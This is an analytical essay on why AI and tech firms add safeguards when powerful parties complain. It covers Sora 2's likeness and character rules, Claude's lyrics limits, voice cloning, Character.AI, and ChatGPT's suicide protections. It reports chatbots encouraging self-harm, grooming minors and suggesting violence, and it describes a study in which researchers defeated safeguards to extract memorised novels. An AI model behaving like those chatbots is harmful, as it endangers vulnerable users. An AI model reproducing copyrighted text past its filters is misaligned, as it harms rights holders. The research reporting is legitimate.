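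Still, the team that vetted advertisers was not supposed to cost Meta more than 0.15% of its revenue in the first half of 2025, or about $135 million. Stone said this was a projection, not a hard limit, but the manager in charge wrote, "We have specific revenue guardrails." Harm evidently mattered to the staff, but only until reducing it would cost Meta too much revenue.

By the end of 2025, two US senators had asked federal regulators to investigate Meta. The attorney general of the US Virgin Islands had sued the company for knowingly exposing users to fraud, which Meta denies. The European Commission had demanded information about scam ads and said it had doubts about Meta's compliance. Singapore had asked Meta for a formal explanation and planned to extend its verification rules.

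### The changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop paying independent fact-checkers in the United States. Instead, users would add notes to misleading posts, as they do on X. Meta lifted restrictions on some topics of mainstream debate, saying it would focus on illegal and "high severity" material such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and drugs, according to OPB's *Meta replaces fact-checking with X-style community notes* (2025). It also switched off the system that had limited the spread of misinformation in the United States, according to Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading*.

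The November election changed who would run the government, but it did not make false posts less harmful. Many of Trump's supporters regarded fact-checking as censorship. *Meta to End Fact-Checking Program in Shift Ahead of Trump Term* (Isaac and Schleifer, 2025) described Meta's executives as moving swiftly after the election to repair their relations with conservatives. Zuckerberg mentioned the new political environment in the announcement, according to *Meta ending third-party fact-checking partnership with US partners, including PolitiFact* (Sanders and Catalanello, 2025). As may have happened near some paper mills, powerful people wanted less protection. The people false posts might hurt were a diffuse group with no comparable way to press for keeping it.

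Zuckerberg's stated reason was that the old system had led to "too many mistakes and too much censorship" (Hammer, 2025, *Meta ends fact-checking program on Facebook and Instagram*). The complaint had some basis, since when Meta's reviewers rechecked ordinary users' posts under cross-check, they found most of them acceptable. Zuckerberg may also have sincerely wanted fewer limits on speech, in which case the values account explains the decision. But Meta had known about such mistakes for years, and the election explains the timing of the decision better than either the mistakes or Zuckerberg's values do.

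Meta introduced users' notes in the United States first and said it would later expand them to other countries. Meanwhile, it continued to rely on independent fact-checkers in the rest of the world, including Europe, where platforms face stricter laws.

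## Film characters, famous people and ordinary artists in AI generators

Hollywood studios can do far more damage to an AI company than the victims of scam ads could do to Meta. They own valuable copyrights, employ many lawyers and can grant or refuse licences. But when OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, it protected the studios' characters less than it protected an ordinary person's face.

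### What Sora 2 blocked at launch

Sora 2 turned written descriptions into short videos with sound, which users could share in an app much like TikTok. Shortly before the launch, OpenAI told studios and talent agencies that users could generate their characters unless the owners opted out, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Music Business Worldwide. The app was not supposed to depict recognisable public figures unless they opted in. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had generally treated "likeness and copyright distinctly."

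Sora gave private people the same protection as stars. According to OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), which describes the model's risks and safeguards, Sora blocked videos of real people unless they had recorded themselves for the app and agreed to let others use their likeness. OpenAI also restricted uploads of realistic photos of people.

| | At launch | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Living people | Blocked unless they opted in | Stronger filters in October 2025; by March 2026, users could upload photos of other people after declaring that they had consent |
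| Film and television characters | Allowed unless the owner objected | On 3 October, OpenAI promised something closer to opt-in |
| Dead public figures | Allowed | OpenAI blocked Martin Luther King Jr. on 16 October and let other estates request the same |
| Existing music and living musicians | Imitations blocked | Same |

Power alone doesn't easily explain the first two rows. Most of the people whose faces OpenAI protected had never heard of Sora, and they had much less power over the company than Disney did. Legal exposure doesn't explain the difference very well either, because studios had at least as strong a claim over their characters as most people have over their faces. Harm explains it better, since a fake video can humiliate a real person or help a fraudster impersonate them, while the owner of a misused cartoon character loses money and control. It was also easier to refuse nearly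 all real faces than to check who had agreed.

OpenAI had also built filters against sexual material, terrorist propaganda and the promotion of self-harm. In tests with thousands of prompts designed to defeat them, the filters stopped 99.7% of self-harm content, 98.4% of sexual content that used a real person's likeness and 96% of other sexual content. The system card gives no comparable score for copyrighted characters.

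OpenAI said in *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025) that it blocked attempts to imitate living musicians or existing musical works. Record companies and film studios are both rich, and both had already sued AI developers, so neither power nor liability easily explains why OpenAI protected songs from the start but not characters. It may have expected the characters to attract more users.

### The retreat on 3 October

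Gizmodo reported that on Sora's first day, users said it would not generate Mickey Mouse or Darth Vader. It cited a Reuters report that Disney had opted out. Characters whose owners had not opted out soon filled the app. Users put SpongeBob SquarePants in fake police footage, and some depicted him as a Nazi.

Opting out was laborious because copyright owners had to make individual requests and could not ask OpenAI to exclude everything they owned, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI’s Sora 2 Stresses Hollywood’s Uneasy Alliance With AI*. Futurism's *Opting In to Opt Out* reports that talent agencies also complained that OpenAI had told some owners they would have to opt out and others that they would not. WME, one of the largest agencies, opted out all its clients at once. Disney wrote to OpenAI that copyright law did not require Disney to opt out.

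Notice and takedown puts a similar burden on owners, but Sora made the videos itself, so OpenAI had less reason than YouTube to expect a safe harbour.

On 3 October, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in a post titled *Sora update #1* to give owners more control over their characters, "similar to the opt-in model for likeness but with additional controls." He said that owners would be able to forbid the use of their characters altogether and that OpenAI would try sharing revenue with those who allowed it.

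This did not satisfy the studios. On 6 October, their trade association, the Motion Picture Association, insisted in *MPA Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recent Release of Sora 2* (2025) that preventing infringement was OpenAI's responsibility. The new filters were also incomplete, and TheWrap's reporter quickly generated a dancing Godzilla and some *Star Wars* spaceships.

OpenAI changed its policy within three days, and the harm to studios can hardly have changed much in that time. Altman later said that the change came from talking to stakeholders and that the videos had "felt more different to images than people expected," according to *OpenAI wasn’t expecting Sora’s copyright drama*. The company may therefore have learned something about how much people minded. Since it had discussed the issue at length before the launch and already knew who owned the characters, it probably learned mainly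 how strongly the owners would react.

### Dead celebrities, living actors and everybody else

Users could also make videos of dead public figures, including Princess Diana, John F. Kennedy and Malcolm X. Some videos showed Martin Luther King Jr. stealing from a shop or saying racist things. OpenAI blocked videos of King after his estate complained, according to NPR's *OpenAI blocks MLK Jr. videos on Sora after 'disrespectful depictions'* (2025). OpenAI said there were "strong free speech interests" in depicting historical figures but that families should ultimately have control. Other estates could also ask OpenAI to exclude a person, Fortune (2025) reported.

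Free speech is a reasonable argument for letting people make films about the dead, and requiring every family's permission would rule out a lot of satire and history. But OpenAI did not distinguish respectful or political videos from degrading ones, and it let families decide only if they found out about the videos and complained. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article in the University of Miami's law review, criticises OpenAI for making families search the internet for misuse. The estate of a famous civil rights leader can do this more easily than the family of a minor actor. Legal exposure only partly explains OpenAI's response to King's estate, because California gives heirs rights over a celebrity's likeness for 70 years after death, so other estates may also have had claims.

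The safeguard for living people failed at least once for a well-known person. During the first weeks, users generated videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had not opted in, and he told SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union. On 20 October, OpenAI issued a joint statement with Cranston, the union and three talent agency organisations, in which it expressed regret and said it had strengthened its safeguards. SAG-AFTRA (2025) agreed in the statement that opt-in had been OpenAI's policy "from the start." The actors' power therefore did not create the rule, but it probably made OpenAI enforce it better, and a private person whose face got through the same filter would not have had a union to represent them.

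In March 2026, OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* described a looser rule for photos, which let users animate pictures of family and friends if they declared that the people in them had consented. OpenAI said it applied particularly strict filters to these videos and still tried to block public figures who had not opted in. A false declaration could therefore get around the consent rule for a private person, but not for a public figure whom the filter recognised. This may not have been deliberate favouritism, since software can recognise a famous face more easily than it can verify consent.

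The day after publishing those rules, OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, and the app shut on 26 April. Downloads had fallen by 45% by January, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Field's *Why OpenAI killed Sora* (2026) reported that the product used an enormous amount of computing power without earning enough to justify it. The closure was therefore not a safeguard. Many users had complained about the limits on characters, which might have contributed to the fall in downloads, but the app's novelty could also have worn off.

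### ByteDance's Seedance

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, released its video generator Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. Users made lifelike videos of copyrighted characters and of actors, including one of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt. The Motion Picture Association objected almost at once. Its chairman, Charles Rivkin, accused ByteDance of launching a service "without meaningful safeguards against infringement," according to *MPA’s Rivkin calls out ByteDance infringement* (Mann, 2026).

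Disney sent ByteDance a cease-and-desist letter, and four other studios followed. By 16 February ByteDance had promised to "strengthen current safeguards," according to AFP's *ByteDance vows to boost safeguards after AI model infringement claims* (2026). Four days later the Motion Picture Association sent its own letter, its first to a major AI company. The association wanted "far more than general statements" and gave ByteDance until 27 February to list the steps it had taken, according to Axios' *Motion Picture Association sends cease-and-desist letter to ByteDance over Seedance 2.0* (2026).

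On 17 August, ByteDance and the MPA announced an agreement on safeguards for ByteDance's video and image generators. According to PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026), ByteDance had built the safeguards into new versions released in July. The MPA praised them, but Knapp (2026), in *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok*, noted that the companies did not readily share details. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell how well the safeguards work or whether they protect an independent animator as well as a studio.

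OpenAI is a useful comparison because it made a similar product to ByteDance's and faced the same studios. Before anybody complained, OpenAI had an opt-in rule for living people, while ByteDance's protection for actors was missing or very weak. After the complaints, both promised within days to protect the studios' characters. The companies' own beliefs and expectations may explain the initial difference, but pressure from the studios is the most likely reason their later responses were so similar.

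Olson would have expected the studios to organise easily. The Motion Picture Association had seven member companies when Sora 2 came out, and each owned enough famous characters to justify paying lawyers even if the others did nothing.

### Why the studios won

Clear legal title helped. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, said that many Sora videos of cartoon characters would infringe copyright and that OpenAI was exposing itself to "quite a lot of copyright lawsuits," according to CNBC's *AI Sam Altman and the Sora copyright gamble* (2025). Such lawsuits could be expensive. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had recently agreed to pay at least $1.5 billion to settle one over pirated books.

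But the studios had the same rights on launch day as they had three days later. A small comic-book artist also owns the copyright in an original character, but often cannot credibly threaten to enforce it. American law allows statutory damages only if the owner registered the work in time, which studios do routinely and many artists do not. A studio with 1,000 registered works could claim up to $150 million if a court found that a company had wilfully copied all of them. An illustrator who had not registered a drawing would have to prove an actual loss or the infringer's profits, and the loss might be only a licence fee of a few hundred dollars.

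The prospect of licensing income gave OpenAI another reason to compromise. In December 2025, Disney agreed to license more than 200 characters to Sora for three years and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The terms excluded actors' likenesses and characters' voices and barred scenes with sex, drugs or alcohol, according to *Disney Teams Up With OpenAI*. OpenAI was to pay for the licence entirely in stock warrants, which give the right to buy shares, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026). Disney and OpenAI abandoned the deal when Sora closed, before any money was paid.

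Studios could hardly sell licences for characters that users could already generate for free, so both sides had an interest in blocking unlicensed use. Content ID works for similar reasons. Yet income and power are not fully separate explanations, because Disney could demand good terms only if it could make trouble for OpenAI by refusing. The studios had legal title to enforce and enough resources to make enforcement believable. If title alone had been enough, OpenAI would have required permission from every owner before the launch.

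Altman said he wanted to "apply the same standard towards everyone," but OpenAI committed to blocking "well-known characters," according to NPR (2025). A filter can only block characters that its developers recognise or that someone has reported to them. Obscure characters might need less protection, since a model is less likely to reproduce something that rarely appeared in its training data, but an artist whose character was reproduced would still have to notice and complain.

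### Song lyrics in Claude

Music publishers obtained a more formal promise from Anthropic. Universal, Concord, ABKCO and others sued the company in October 2023, alleging that Claude reproduced their lyrics without a licence. On 30 December 2024, Anthropic agreed to keep its existing limits on reproducing copyrighted lyrics, apply them to future models and investigate any report from the publishers that the limits were not working. The publishers can return to court if they are not satisfied, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2024).

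Once the court adopted the agreement, Anthropic had a legal duty to the publishers to keep the limits, so they were no longer entirely voluntary. Anthropic says it already had the limits, so the lawsuit may have preserved a safeguard rather than created one. But that statement does not show whether Anthropic had them before the publishers sued, or how much it improved them afterwards. Details of how the limits work are hidden in the public version of the agreement.

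The limits could also benefit songwriters who never sued, if Claude's filter blocks long passages of any lyrics rather than only those in the publishers' catalogues. Only the publishers can enforce the agreement. It restricted what Claude's users could see but, as IPWatchdog's *Putting AI Guardrails Around Output* explains, left open the publishers' larger objection to Anthropic's use of lyrics as training data.

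### What OpenAI offered other creators

In May 2024, OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that was supposed to recognise copyrighted text, images, audio and video and let the owners say whether OpenAI could train on them (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works*). OpenAI planned to have it ready by 2025.

OpenAI missed that deadline. According to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025), former staff told TechCrunch that the company had rarely treated Media Manager as important, and one said, "To be honest, I don’t remember anyone working on it." Photographers could already ask OpenAI to exclude their pictures from training, but they had to submit and describe each one. At an assumed two minutes per picture, a hypothetical photographer with 20,000 photos would need 667 hours, or nearly 17 working weeks. Ed Newton-Rex, who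 campaigns for fairer treatment of creators, expected most of them never to hear of Media Manager, let alone use it.

Studios faced the same kind of burden when OpenAI told them to object individually to Sora's use of their characters, but they got a new policy in three days. Their demand was easier to meet, however, because OpenAI can add a filter for SpongeBob to a finished product, while Media Manager would have had to find copies of millions of works across the internet, many with no indication of who made them. That difficulty is a good explanation for a delay, but a weaker one for why staff recalled that the tool was not a priority.

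Photographers and writers had some power, since some had sued OpenAI, and the company presumably announced Media Manager partly to answer such critics. But announcing a tool takes much less work than building one, and scattered creators had little leverage to make OpenAI finish it.

Another of OpenAI's limits, however, protects artists who had little legal power to demand it. When OpenAI introduced the image generator DALL·E 3 in 2023, it made the system decline requests for pictures in the style of a living artist, even though copyright generally does not protect a style. In March 2025, users of a newer image generator in ChatGPT made huge numbers of pictures that resembled the films of Studio Ghibli, a Japanese animation company. OpenAI said that it still refused to imitate individual living artists but allowed "broader studio styles," so it was more cautious about individual artists than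 about a famous studio. The rule mainly helps artists well known enough for users to name and for the model to imitate, but it is still evidence that OpenAI sometimes goes beyond what powerful owners can enforce.

### Whose voice a company will refuse to clone

Software can clone a voice from a short recording, and fraudsters have used clones to pose as relatives in trouble. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls in which a fake recording of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in a primary election. Researchers linked the recording to software from ElevenLabs. The company soon announced a list of "no-go voices" that its software would not clone, beginning with candidates for American president and British prime minister.

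Blocking these voices makes sense if safeguards follow the size of the harm, because a convincing fake of a candidate could mislead millions of people. But it doesn't protect a grandmother who hears a clone of her grandson asking for bail money. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, tested six voice-cloning products in 2025. Four of them, including ElevenLabs, had no technical check that the speaker had agreed to the clone. The testers only had to tick a box stating that they had the right to use the voice. The other two, Descript and Resemble AI, added steps that made unauthorised cloning harder, though not impossible.

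A list can't protect everybody, since the company would need a sample of every voice. Asking the speaker to record a particular sentence can protect people the company has never heard of, and Descript did roughly that, so the weaker check was at least partly a choice. The weaker check is also easier for honest customers, and a company that loses nothing when a stranger is defrauded may well value that convenience more than the protection.

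### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error message whenever it was about to write the name "David Mayer." They then found several other names that did the same. Edwards (2024), in *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why*, connected some of them to earlier complaints about the chatbot's false statements.

Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT described him as a criminal in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. Jonathan Turley, an American law professor, had written publicly about a sexual harassment accusation that ChatGPT invented against him. Guido Scorza, whose name was also blocked, was a board member of the Italian data protection authority, which had temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's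 name by mistake, and restored it. Nobody outside the company has fully explained the remaining names, so there is no proof that every block followed a threat.

The harm to Hood and Turley was serious, and OpenAI could have learned of it from their complaints, so the form of the remedy is more revealing than the fact that OpenAI responded. A model that invents crimes for one person can invent them for others, but a filter on a name helps only the person who complained. It can even harm other people with that name, who could no longer use ChatGPT to edit a CV with "Brian Hood" on it. OpenAI was presumably also trying to make its models more accurate in general, but that is slow, and a filter offers quick protection against a lawsuit.

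### Which lawsuits vendors insure against

AI companies also promise to pay some of their business customers' legal bills. In September 2023, Microsoft said it would defend commercial customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot assistants, and pay any damages, provided they had left Microsoft's filters on. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic made similar promises in the following months.

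These indemnities covered claims over intellectual property. They did not generally cover customers whose chatbot had defamed someone, given dangerous medical advice or discriminated against a job applicant. Adobe's terms for its image generator Firefly also covered claims over privacy and the right to control one's likeness, but they did not cover harm in general.

Such a promise makes copyright filters more valuable to the vendor that gives it. Suppose that 10,000 customers each have a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of facing a copyright suit that costs $2 million. The vendor should expect to pay $20 million a year, and a filter that halved the number of suits would save it $10 million. If customers faced the same risk from defamation suits but had to pay for those themselves, a defamation filter would not reduce the vendor's indemnity payments.

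The indemnities protect customers rather than artists. Vendors offered them because large businesses were afraid to buy AI tools without them. It is also fair for vendors to bear the copyright risk, because they choose the training data and customers can't inspect it. By contrast, a customer who uses a chatbot to screen job applicants has more control over the resulting harm. It would therefore be too cynical to read the indemnities simply as a ranking of whom vendors care about. Still, the businesses that buy the software could demand cover for the lawsuits they feared most, while the people whom a chatbot might defame were not party to the contract.

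### How well copyright safeguards hold

Even powerful copyright owners do not get reliable protection. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether four widely used models would reproduce copyrighted books they had memorised in training. The figures below show how much of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* each model reproduced almost word for word.

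| Model | Share of the book reproduced | Did the researchers have to defeat a safeguard? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so the table is not a fair ranking of the companies. GPT-4.1 took far more attempts than Claude to get started and eventually refused to continue. These models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently.

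J. K. Rowling and her publishers have as much legal and financial power as almost anyone in the book trade, yet two of the models output most of the novel without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. Part of the reason is technical. A popular book appears on the internet in many copies and quotations, so a model tends to memorise it more thoroughly than an obscure one. The most powerful authors may therefore need the strongest filters just to be as well protected as authors whose work the model has barely memorised.

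Claude's result also shows how little one can infer from a promise about safeguards. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, less than two months after it agreed to apply its limits on lyrics to future models. The experiment does not show that Anthropic broke the agreement, because it tested books rather than lyrics and the researchers deliberately defeated a safeguard. But a filter that stops an ordinary request for a song may not stop a determined user from extracting a novel. Ordinary requests probably matter more to most copyright owners, because someone who wants to read *Harry Potter* without paying can find a pirated copy much more easily than they can extract the book from a model.

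## Children and suicidal users of chatbots

On 18 September 2025, twelve days before OpenAI released Sora 2, Disney told Character.AI to stop using its characters. People use Character.AI to chat with AI characters that other users have created, and many of these imitated figures from Disney, Pixar, Marvel and *Star Wars* films. By 30 September, the company said it had removed them.

Parents had been suing Character.AI since October 2024 over much worse harm, including the death of a 14-year-old boy. The company responded to them too, but its strongest protection for children, ending their open-ended conversations with its chatbots, didn't take effect until 25 November 2025. That was 13 months after the parents began suing, whereas Disney got what it had asked for within 12 days.

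### What Disney asked for

Disney accused Character.AI of confusing "vulnerable young people" into believing that Disney had approved the chatbots, according to MLex's *Disney sends cease and desist letter to Character.AI* (2025). The letter also cited a report by two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, which found chatbots grooming and emotionally manipulating users of accounts registered to children. Disney called some of the chatbots "sexually exploitive and otherwise harmful and dangerous to children," as quoted in TheWrap's *Disney Hits Character.AI With Cease-and-Desist Over Unauthorized Character Use*.

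In the letter, Disney objected to this danger because it offended customers and damaged the company's reputation. Removing the Disney characters solved that problem but did little for children, who could still talk to all the other characters. Character.AI's own language model wrote every character's words, so a chatbot that behaved badly as a Disney prince could do the same under another name.

Character.AI may not have had a legal duty to remove the characters. *Infringement Through Imitation* (Herrera, 2026) considers the question unsettled but concludes that such chatbots most likely infringe copyright and that the platform should be liable. The company also had a commercial reason to cooperate. It told TheWrap that it wanted to help owners create "revenue-generating experiences" with their characters, much as OpenAI wanted to license characters for Sora.

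### What Character.AI changed after the lawsuits

Megan Garcia, a mother in Florida, filed the first lawsuit seven months after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had formed a deep relationship with Character.AI chatbots, according to Duffy in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. Garcia alleged that the company had no proper safeguards against such a relationship and did not respond adequately when Sewell mentioned harming himself.

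That December, two families in Texas sued over an 11-year-old and a 17-year-old. They alleged that a chatbot had encouraged self-harm and suggested that killing one's parents could be a reasonable response to limits on screen time.

| Date | What had just happened | What Character.AI did for minors |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Garcia sued the same day | Limited sexual conversations, added moderation and improved detection of talk about self-harm |
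| December 2024 | The Texas families had sued days earlier | Introduced a separate, more cautious model for teenagers, pop-ups with a crisis line, and more reminders that characters are not real |
| March 2025 | More families had joined the litigation | Let parents see how long their children used the app and which characters they talked to |
| 29 October 2025 | Two senators had announced a bill the day before | Limited open-ended chats to two hours a day, with further cuts to follow |
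| 25 November 2025 | The transition period ended | Ended open-ended chats for under-18s and introduced new age checks |

The first two changes came very soon after lawsuits, but the company must have begun work on them earlier. In October 2024 it said it had invested significantly in safety over the previous six months (Anderson, 2024, *Character.AI Enhances Safety Measures with New Features for User Protection*). It would therefore have started after Sewell's death but before his mother, Garcia, sued. If it did not yet know about the death, concern about harm explains the investment better than her lawsuit does. In December it said it had developed the teenagers' model during the previous month, so that work began after Garcia's lawsuit but before the Texas one.

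These earlier efforts gave parents little power to protect their children. Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024) reports that the parents in both lawsuits said they had not known their children were using the app, and that parents still had no clear way to find out in December 2024. Like DuPont's neighbours, they could not object because they did not know what was happening.

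Character.AI was fairly candid about why it ended the chats. It cited questions from regulators and news reports about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It also said it had consulted safety experts and parents. The FTC was then examining Character.AI and six other chatbot companies. Character.AI went further than its competitors. Its decision affected about 10% of its 20 million users, which put a tenth of its revenue at risk if those users brought in as much per person as adults. The company evidently accepted a real loss, but only when regulators and legislators were threatening to impose a larger one.

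### Whether Disney's request was simply easier

Removing Disney's characters was easier than excluding minors, which explains part of the difference between 12 days and 13 months. Disney could name its characters, and anyone could search the site to check whether they were gone. To exclude minors reliably, a company has to estimate the age of people who may lie about it. If software judged age correctly 95% of the time on a site with 2 million minors and 18 million adults, it would miss 100,000 minors and wrongly shut out 900,000 adults.

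But Character.AI could have taken a large first step without such software. More than 2.1 million of its American accounts were registered to minors, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Duncan, 2026). By December 2024 the company was sorting users by age to give teenagers their own model, so it could have stopped open-ended chats for those who said they were under 18. When it eventually announced that it would do so, the change took only 27 days.

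Character.AI may have hoped that the milder measures would be enough. Trying them was reasonable, since many teenagers enjoyed the app and ending their conversations could also hurt them. In KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, a Berkeley bioethics professor warned that children who lost an AI companion too quickly might be at risk of self-harm. Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but also worried about the sudden loss, according to Nolan (2025), in *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*.

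A fairer comparison for Disney's characters is other characters that people wanted removed. Journalists found chatbots on Character.AI that imitated Sewell and two dead British teenagers, Brianna Ghey and Molly Russell. They also found one modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, which kept flirting with a reporter after she told it she was a child. Character.AI removed the Epstein chatbot and several others after the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported them. These were about as easy to delete as Disney's characters, and the company deleted them for people who had no trademark to enforce.

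Character.AI seems to have removed specific characters fairly readily after someone with an audience or a legal claim complained. It was much slower to change the part of its product that kept teenagers talking, which was harder to define and more valuable to the business. This difference is evidence against explaining the company's response simply as a contest between a rich company and poor families.

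### How many ChatGPT users may be suicidal

ChatGPT is a general assistant rather than a companion app, but people confide in it too. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, the company estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With about 800 million weekly users at the time, this came to

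0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1.2 million people a week

The estimate is uncertain because such conversations are rare. If a detector wrongly flagged one in 1,000 of the remaining users (a hypothetical rate), it would produce about 800,000 false alarms. A detector can also miss people who hide their intentions. The estimate indicates how many people could be hurt if ChatGPT responded badly, but not how many it has harmed, since most of them may have been suicidal before they opened it and some may have found it helpful.

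Very few suicidal users could make OpenAI do anything. People in a suicidal crisis are unlikely to organise a campaign, and if they die, somebody else has to find their conversations.

### The Raine lawsuit and OpenAI's safeguards

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found his conversations with ChatGPT and sued OpenAI on 26 August, saying the chatbot had given him information about suicide methods in the last months of his life (The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025)). They later alleged that OpenAI had intentionally weakened its safeguards before his death (ConsumerAffairs' *OpenAI adds new safeguards to ChatGPT amid rising mental-health concerns*). OpenAI replied that the complaint quoted his chats selectively and left out "difficult facts about Adam's mental health and life circumstances" (OpenAI's *Our approach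 to mental health-related litigation* (2025)).

On the day the lawsuit was filed, OpenAI described its existing protections in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) and promised more.

| Safeguard in ChatGPT | First announced | Delivered | Time from the lawsuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing to give instructions for self-harm | Early 2023 | Early 2023 | More than two years before |
| Reminders to take a break | 4 August 2025 | 4 August 2025 | 22 days before |
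| Parental controls | 26 August 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 34 days after |
| Better responses to people in crisis | In outline, 4 August 2025 | 3 October 2025 | 38 days after |
| Automatic age estimation | 16 September 2025 | From 20 January 2026 | 147 days after |
| Alerts to an adult's chosen contact | As an idea, 26 August 2025 | From 7 May 2026 | 254 days after |

OpenAI's oldest safeguard for suicidal users, training its models not to encourage self-harm, is good evidence that developers respond to the harm they expect or to their own values. OpenAI described this safeguard on the day of the lawsuit, when it had an obvious interest in looking careful, but its March 2023 description of GPT-4 had already discussed such training. No bereaved family had sued the company by then. It protected suicidal users because it expected harm, because its staff cared, or because it foresaw a scandal.

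However, OpenAI admitted that the safeguard became less reliable in long conversations. ChatGPT might recommend a crisis line at first but give a dangerous answer many messages later. Protection was therefore weakest for the users who talked to ChatGPT longest and perhaps depended on it most.

OpenAI had also begun some of the later work before the Raines sued. Three weeks before the lawsuit, OpenAI admitted in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that its GPT-4o model had sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency, and said it was working with more than 90 physicians. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) dates the first work on parental controls to "earlier this year." The lawsuit can't have started these projects, but it may have sped them up. A week after the Raines sued, OpenAI promised to release the parental controls within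 a month, and did so.

OpenAI's models became considerably better at responding to users in crisis. In OpenAI's test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, the 15 August version of GPT-5 responded as the company wanted in 77% of cases and the 3 October version in 91%. On a separate test covering psychosis, mania and similar problems, the score rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI set the standards itself, and it chose hard cases, so the scores do not show how often the models fail in ordinary use. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o also found 52% fewer undesirable answers about suicide, although they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

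The August scores are informative despite these limits. OpenAI had worked on suicide for years and had only recently begun measuring other mental health emergencies systematically, so its earlier efforts went to the danger most likely to kill someone. But the size of the improvement in seven weeks suggests that OpenAI could have provided better protection some time earlier if it had made this a higher priority.

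Age estimation served more than one purpose. OpenAI estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signals such as the hours when the account is active, and applies the stricter settings when the estimate is uncertain, according to its *Our approach to age prediction* (2026). An adult misjudged as a minor can regain full access by sending a selfie to an identity-checking service. OpenAI introduced the system while preparing to allow adult content, according to Reuters' *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026). A company that wants to sell sexual content to adults needs a way to keep children out, so OpenAI might have built age estimation even if the Raines had not sued.

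In August 2026 OpenAI combined its protections for teenagers in a separate version called ChatGPT for Teens. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company instructs the model not to use romantic language with teenagers, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings.

### Meta's written rules for chatbots and children

Character.AI and OpenAI could say that they did not intend their chatbots' behavior. Meta could not say this as easily, because its internal guidelines, which Reuters revealed in August 2025, allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children and comment on their attractiveness. Nolan reports that Meta called the examples in the guidelines inaccurate and said it had removed them.

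Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the day after the story appeared, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies ten days later. By the end of the month, Meta was retraining its chatbots not to have romantic conversations with teenagers or discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with them. In October it announced controls that would let parents block its AI characters and see summaries of what their children discussed with the characters. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters until it had a new version ready.

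Ignorance is unlikely to explain Meta's conduct, since its own staff had written the rules. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them and before any official had acted, so the prospect of publicity was enough to prompt that easy first step. The more burdensome limits came after officials became involved. Meta handled scam ads similarly, but it applied its chatbot changes well beyond the places that had threatened it with a law.

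### How the families gained power

Under Olson's theory, a person acts alone only if they have an unusually big stake. Garcia and the Raines each had one, though money was probably a small part of it. Parental controls protect the children of people who never sued, unlike the filter that stopped ChatGPT from writing Brian Hood's name.

But parents need lawyers who understand both the technology and the law. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represented families against Character.AI, had already specialised in similar cases against social networks. Jain's organisation, Tech Justice Law, has sued both Character.AI and OpenAI. Such groups can reuse their research from one case to the next. If preparing the first case costs $2 million (an invented figure), few families could pay for it, but spread over 40 cases it comes to $50,000 each.

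In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead, including her claim that the app was a defective product. The judge declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's words as speech protected by the First Amendment. The ruling did not establish that Character.AI was responsible for Sewell's death, but it made similar lawsuits a more serious threat to chatbot companies.

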